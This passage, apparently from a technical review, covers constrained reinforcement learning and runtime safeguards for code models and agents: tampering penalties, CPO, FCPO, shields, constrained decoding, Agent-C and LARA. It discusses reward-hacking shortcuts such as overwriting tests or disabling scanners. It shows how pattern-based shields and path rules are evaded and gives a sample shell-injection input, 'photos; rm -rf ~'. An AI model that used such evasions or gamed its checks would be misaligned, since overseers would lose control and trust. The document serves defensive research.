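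However, the penalty is weaker than it looks, because each attempt keeps the score of its best submission. A model that has already submitted a legitimate partial proof loses almost nothing by trying a forbidden shortcut afterwards. The training is protected because a detected shortcut never earns the bonus. A shortcut that the audit misses would earn the full bonus, and the search for forbidden constructs covers only those on its list.

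Large penalties can also obscure small differences between the other scores. Suppose seven honest attempts score between 0.4 and 0.6 and an eighth scores −2. The eighth raises the group's standard deviation from about 0.06 to 0.83, which shrinks the difference in advantage between the best and worst honest attempts from 3.3 to 0.24. In PPO, by contrast, Ma and colleagues found that a learned value model picked up the large penalties in preference to the graded part of the score, which reversed the intended ranking.

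### When each method fits

An ordered score ranks single outputs, but training maximises the average score, so it may still favour a model that sometimes produces the worst outcome. Suppose a working, secure program scores 1, a secure program that fails scores 0, and a vulnerable program scores −1. Style B passes its tests 70% of the time and is vulnerable 5% of the time. If passing and vulnerability are independent, it averages 0.615. A third style that is never vulnerable but passes only half the time averages 0.5. Training therefore favours B, even though the score ranks every vulnerable program below a secure one that fails. The penalty would have to exceed 3.3 to reverse this, so it needs tuning just as any fixed weight does.

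Ordered scores therefore suit violations that a checker can detect reliably and that a model can avoid completely without losing reward it could earn honestly. Altering a specification, overwriting the tests and disabling the scanner are good candidates, because an honest solution never requires tampering and nobody needs to decide what rate of it is acceptable.

Vulnerabilities are different because they occur in genuine attempts at the task, and avoiding the last few may mean losing many working programs. If an organisation can state the rate it will tolerate, that rate can be set as a limit and enforced with either a multiplier or a moderate penalty on the excess. The penalty is simpler when a rough upper bound on the multiplier is available and batches are large. For preferences with no threshold, such as shorter code or a consistent style, a fixed weight is enough.

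A training run can combine these methods. A team could score tampering below every honest attempt, set a 1% limit on vulnerable programs, and give a small fixed bonus for brevity. Under GRPO, it would help to leave attempts that fail the audit out of the standard deviation used for the others, so that one case of tampering doesn't hide the differences between honest programs.

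## Trust-region updates, shields and constrained decoding

Multipliers, penalties and ordered scores change what a model is rewarded for. A designer can instead restrict how far each training step moves the model, or which outputs it can produce.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to stay near its limit, not only the final one. Their method, CPO, looks at each step for the best policy that meets the cost limit and also lies in a trust region, a small neighbourhood of the current policy measured by KL divergence. Solving this exactly would be too expensive, so CPO approximates the reward and the cost by straight lines and the divergence by a quadratic:

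$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top \Delta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the weights, $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of the reward and the cost, and $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ is the current excess over the limit. The Fisher information matrix $H$ describes how quickly the policy changes in each direction, and $\delta$ sets the size of the trust region. The solution is

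$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\mu} H^{-1}(g - \lambda b)$$

where $\mu$ is the multiplier for the trust region and $\lambda$ the one for the cost. CPO therefore also uses a multiplier, but calculates it afresh at every step instead of adjusting the previous one.

If the current policy is far over the limit, no step inside the trust region can bring it back. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the largest permitted step that lowers the cost:

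$$\Delta = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b$$

In both cases, CPO shortens the step if the sampled data show that it would break the constraints.

In the two-style example, suppose that training adjusts only the log-odds of style A. The model starts with half its programs in style A, so 17.5% are vulnerable, which is above the 10% limit. With $\delta = 0.01$, one step can cut the share of A by about 7 percentage points, which lowers the vulnerability rate by less than 2 points. CPO takes four recovery steps to bring the share down to about 24%, and a fifth step reaches the limit at about 20%. There the calculated multiplier is 0.8 and the best update is zero, so the model stays at the best mixture instead of oscillating around it.

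### The bound on violations and the cost of each step

Achiam and colleagues prove that if CPO solves its update problem exactly, before the straight-line approximation, the new policy's cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. The extra term allows for the fact that the new policy visits different states from the old one, while the samples come from the old one.

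For code written token by token, this bound is too loose to help. With $\delta = 0.01$, a discount of 0.99 and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, it permits an excess of 140, although an indicator cost for a finished program cannot exceed 1. Reducing the excess to 0.01 would require a $\delta$ of about $5 \times 10^{-11}$, and training would make little progress. If a whole program counts as one step, the extra term disappears because the policy does not affect which prompts arrive. Errors from sampling and the linear approximation remain, and the bound does not cover them.

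Achiam and colleagues recommend a safety margin for such errors. In most of their tests, they increased the cost by a learned estimate of the chance that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. This removed almost all of the remaining excess.

The matrix $H$ makes CPO computationally demanding for large models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, $H$ would have 49 quintillion entries. CPO avoids storing it by using the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of $H$ with a vector. Each product takes at least as much computation as an extra gradient calculation, and CPO has to solve one system for the reward and another for the cost. With ten rounds per system, it computes twenty products before every update. Each working vector takes 28 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The networks in the 2017 experiments had only thousands of parameters.

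*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) proposes FOCOPS, a method that requires less computation. It first finds the best update as if every action probability could be set freely, a problem with a nearly closed-form solution. It then fits the network to that solution with ordinary gradients, so it never needs $H$.

### What Safety Gym found

In their 2017 tests on simulated robots, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO kept to its limits more consistently than a primal-dual method. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a later and larger comparison by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, found the opposite. It introduced Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step attempt.

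The table gives averages over 18 tasks with three training runs each. Both columns are relative to ordinary PPO, which ignores the cost. CPO builds on TRPO, an unconstrained trust-region method.

| Method | Reward | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 |

CPO earned more reward largely because it exceeded the cost limit. Ray and colleagues attribute this to its approximation errors and suggest that their tasks are harder than the earlier ones. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier probably copes better here because it accumulates the excess cost, so a persistent error keeps raising the penalty until the cost comes down. CPO recalculates from scratch at each step and can repeat the same error indefinitely.

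The comparison was not entirely even, because Ray and colleagues left out the learned safety margin. The multipliers also had a clear weakness on the four-legged robot, where PPO with a multiplier stayed close to the limit but earned no reward, apparently because it never learned to walk safely. A code model would fail in the same way if it met its limit by writing empty programs.

### FCPO and starting from an infeasible policy

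*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines a trust region with the exact penalty on excess cost described in the previous section. Its method, FCPO, maximises the predicted reward minus a penalty on any predicted excess. Every update problem then has a solution, however far the starting policy is over the limit, so FCPO needs no separate recovery step. The reward still counts during recovery, so among steps that lower the cost equally, FCPO selects the one that loses the least reward.

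The practical version splits each update into simpler subproblems and uses PPO's clipping in place of the matrix $H$. This should make it easier than CPO to add to existing language-model training. The proof that the excess never grows from one step to the next covers only an idealised version that solves each update exactly.

Sun and colleagues tested five methods on eight simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. FCPO's average cost was below the limit in six tasks and CPO's in four. FOCOPS, a PID-controlled multiplier and the penalty method of Zhang and colleagues each met the limit in three. CPO also took 22% to 32% longer to run. Changing FCPO's penalty from 5 to 40 made little difference, which is expected in theory once the penalty exceeds the right multiplier.

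These results come from one training run per method and task, each tested with ten random seeds. For one task, the table lists identical rewards, costs and standard deviations for CPO and the penalty method, which looks like a copying error. The ranking of the weaker methods is therefore uncertain.

### Shields

A shield leaves the trained policy alone and blocks certain actions before they take effect. If $F(s)$ is the set of forbidden actions in state $s$, the shielded policy is

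$$\pi_{\text{shield}}(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \in F(s) \\[4pt] \dfrac{\pi(a \mid s)}{1 - \sum_{a' \in F(s)} \pi(a' \mid s)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an agent would run the tests with probability 60%, edit a file with probability 30% and delete a folder with probability 10%. If a shield forbids deletion and rescales the other two probabilities to sum to 100%, they become 67% and 33%. Sampling repeatedly until an allowed action comes up gives the same probabilities. If the policy gives all its probability to forbidden actions, rescaling would mean dividing by zero, so a shield also needs a fallback, such as stopping to ask the user.

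Defining $F(s)$ is the difficult part. A shield for Python code might reject any program that contains `os.system(` or `shell=True`, because both let the program run text as shell commands.

```python
# Blocked, although the command is fixed and harmless
subprocess.run("sort log.txt | uniq > lines.txt", shell=True)

# Blocked, and vulnerable if a stranger chooses the folder name
subprocess.run("tar -czf backup.tgz " + folder, shell=True)

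# Allowed, and just as vulnerable
subprocess.run(["sh", "-c", "tar -czf backup.tgz " + folder])
```

If someone enters `photos; rm -rf ~` as the folder name, the last two calls both archive a folder and then delete the user's home directory. The third contains neither banned pattern because it starts the shell by name. Adding `"sh"`, including its quotation marks, to the list would still miss `"bash"`. What makes the code dangerous is that outside text reaches a shell, and a programmer can write that in many ways. A safe version passes the folder name as a separate argument:

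```python
subprocess.run(["tar", "-czf", "backup.tgz", "--", folder])
```

Renormalising also makes the missed flaws slightly more common. Suppose a model writes the second call 9% of the time, the third 1% of the time and the safe version otherwise. The shield cuts the vulnerability rate from 10% to 1.1%, but all the remaining vulnerabilities are ones it misses. Training with the shield on can make these flaws even more common, because code containing them earns the same reward as any other code that passes the tests.

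A model trained under a shield may also not learn to avoid forbidden actions itself. The shielded probabilities do not depend on the network's score for a forbidden action, so training does not directly lower that score. This could explain why the vulnerability rate in SafeCodeRL rose when the shield was removed.

### What a shield can guarantee

A shield can ensure that the model never takes a forbidden action, even if training went badly or an attacker chooses the prompts. This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on an average, but it covers only violations that the shield can recognise before the action takes effect.

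A shield can enforce the rule against using the network after reading a password file, because the history and the next action together show whether the agent is about to break it. If a rule requires the agent to delete its temporary files before finishing, the shield can refuse to let the session end but cannot make the agent delete them. A shield also cannot enforce a 10% limit on vulnerable programs, because no single program breaks it.

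Rules can also leave an agent unable to finish its task. Suppose a rule forbids downloads after the agent reads the password file, and a task requires both reading that file and downloading a package. An agent that reads the file first can never finish. A shield that checks only the next action won't prevent this, but one that looks further ahead could make the agent download the package first.

For agents, a shield often works better in the operating system than as a check on the program's text. If an agent runs in a container without a network connection, no network request will get through, however the code is written.

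### Constrained decoding for secure code

Constrained decoding applies rules while the model generates tokens. In its simplest form, it removes every next token that would break a rule and renormalises the probabilities of the rest, so it acts as a shield on individual tokens.

Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) used two kinds of rules in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*. Some phrases, such as a safe function's name or a check that an array index is in range, had to appear in the program, and others were forbidden. Their main method, constrained beam sampling, keeps several partial programs at once. It extends some by ordinary sampling without forbidden phrases, and others by inserting the next part of a required phrase. It then keeps likely candidates at different stages of meeting the requirements.

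Keeping several candidates helps because removing tokens one by one doesn't make an opening rarer when its permitted continuations are unlikely. Suppose a model starts its programs in two ways, each half the time. After the first opening, the only permitted continuation has a probability of 1%, while after the second every continuation is permitted. Removing tokens still leaves half the programs with the first opening and forces them into the 1% continuation, which may be poor code. Rejecting complete programs would leave the first opening in only 1% of the accepted ones.

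Fu and colleagues tested constrained decoding on 91 prompts covering 34 types of weakness. With the 2.7-billion-parameter model CodeGen, 51.25% of the programs were both correct and secure. Prefix tuning, which trains a small set of extra inputs to steer the model towards secure code, reached 36.3%. Six open models with up to 34 billion parameters all did better with constraints than GPT-4 did without them.

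However, the researchers wrote the constraints by hand for each prompt, knowing which weakness it was likely to trigger. The constrained models therefore received a hint that the others did not, and a developer would need the same knowledge for every new task. A required phrase also doesn't guarantee security, since a program can check an array index after using it.

Later work replaced the phrases with scanners. The gains described earlier were modest for diffusion language models, which revise many tokens at once, and for DeepSeek in Lunghi and colleagues' rewriting experiment.

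### Enforcing rules on tool calls

Tool calls are easier to constrain than programs because each has a name and a short list of arguments. Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues published in December 2025, enforces rules about the order and content of these calls. A developer writes the rules in a small language with terms such as "before", "after" and "for all". Agent-C translates them into logic and handles each call in four steps:

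1. The model proposes a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C looks up any facts that the rules mention, such as who owns an order.
3. An automatic solver checks whether the session could still satisfy every rule if the call went ahead.
4. If it could, the call runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards it and has the model try again, up to a fixed number of times.

With an open model, Agent-C can go back to the start of the call and sample different tokens. With a closed model, it has to send the whole prompt again. If the solver runs out of time, Agent-C treats the call as forbidden, so a timeout can block useful work but cannot allow a violation.

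Kamath and colleagues prove that after every call Agent-C accepts, some continuation of the session could still satisfy all the rules. An agent that must close every file it opens can therefore still open one. If the agent tries to stop with a file still open, Agent-C ends the session with an error. The stronger guarantee, that the whole session followed the rules, covers only sessions that end without such an error.

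The tests used customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The table gives the shop results for Qwen3-32B. DynaGuard uses a language model to judge each call, while AgentSpec uses hand-written rules.

| Protection | Followed the policy | Completed the task within the policy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

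The 100% is expected from the proof. The last column is more informative because it shows that the model still completed tasks when its calls were blocked and it was allowed to try again. AgentSpec completed slightly more of the airline tasks with the same model, 38.7% against 35.8%.

None of these tasks involved writing code, but one of the paper's sample rules shows what would be difficult about coding tasks. It forbids calling the `rm` tool, which deletes files, with the path `/root`. Because the rule compares text, it would allow `/root/` or `/`, which both include that folder. It would also miss a deletion by a Python script the agent runs. An agent with a general command line can therefore get around most rules of this kind, so they work best when each tool performs one narrow operation.

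### A multiplier without training

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, apply a Lagrange multiplier while leaving the model's weights frozen. Their method, LARA, samples several answers to each of a small set of prompts, scores them for reward and cost, and finds the $\lambda$ that minimises

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right] + \lambda d$$

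This is the dual function for the KL-penalised policy described earlier. Its slope is the limit minus that policy's expected cost. The slope never falls as $\lambda$ rises, so a binary search finds the minimum quickly. If the limit changes, only the search has to be repeated, using the same stored scores.

At inference time, the model writes $N$ answers, and LARA returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. LARA can also use this score to guide each token, a method Chittepu and colleagues call a heuristic. They describe the complete-answer version as matching the constrained optimum, but the match holds for the KL-penalised policy in the formula, which is different from the policy of always returning the best of $N$ answers.

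In the two-style example, styles A and B are equally likely at first, and the right multiplier is 1.35 when $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose each program's score is its style's average, so B always ranks above A. With two candidates, LARA returns A only when both are A, which happens a quarter of the time, and 11.25% of the returned programs are vulnerable, above the 10% limit. With three candidates, the rate falls to 8.1%. Any multiplier above 0.8 would give the same results, so the designer has to measure the rate for the chosen number of candidates.

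The experiments used chat models with 3 billion parameters. According to the learned scorers, the calibrated multiplier was close to the smallest value at which answers met the safety limit, and larger values made answers less helpful but only slightly safer. Safe RLHF, which trains the model's weights, still gave the best overall balance. The multiplier made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini's ratings of answers chosen from complete candidates. Chittepu and colleagues argue that this judge does not separate helpfulness from harmlessness, since its two ratings were strongly correlated. This explanation is plausible, but the safety gain still lacks independent confirmation.

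For code, a scanner and a test suite could supply the scores, though users seldom include tests with their requests. If a scanner has to check every candidate, rejecting all flagged programs is simpler and stricter than weighing the warnings. LARA makes more sense when false alarms are common and a flagged program may still be the best candidate.

### How the methods compare

These methods can work alongside a multiplier. A team could use a container to block network access and a multiplier to reduce vulnerabilities that no shield can detect. It could also treat blocked actions as a cost, so that the agent learns not to waste turns on them. The last column of the table covers only the studies discussed here.

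| Method | What it limits | When it acts | What it guarantees | Main expense | Tested on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian training | average cost | training | the average limit, if training converges | noisy multipliers, possible oscillation | yes, in a few studies |
| CPO | average cost and size of each update | training | a bound on each step's excess, too loose for long text | products with a very large matrix | no, simulated robots |
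| FCPO | the same, with a penalty on excess | training | excess never grows, in the idealised version | several subproblems per update | no, simulated robots |
| Shield | listed actions | before each action | no listed action ever occurs | blocked legitimate actions, missed equivalents | yes, within SafeCodeRL |
| Constrained decoding | phrases in the program | while writing | the phrase rules, not security itself | hand-written rules, slower generation | yes, 91 prompts |
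| Agent-C | order and content of tool calls | before each call | the written rules, in sessions that end without an error | solver checks and repeated attempts | no, customer service |
| LARA | average cost | choosing an answer | the average limit for an ideal policy, not for best-of-$N$ | several scored answers per request | no, chat |
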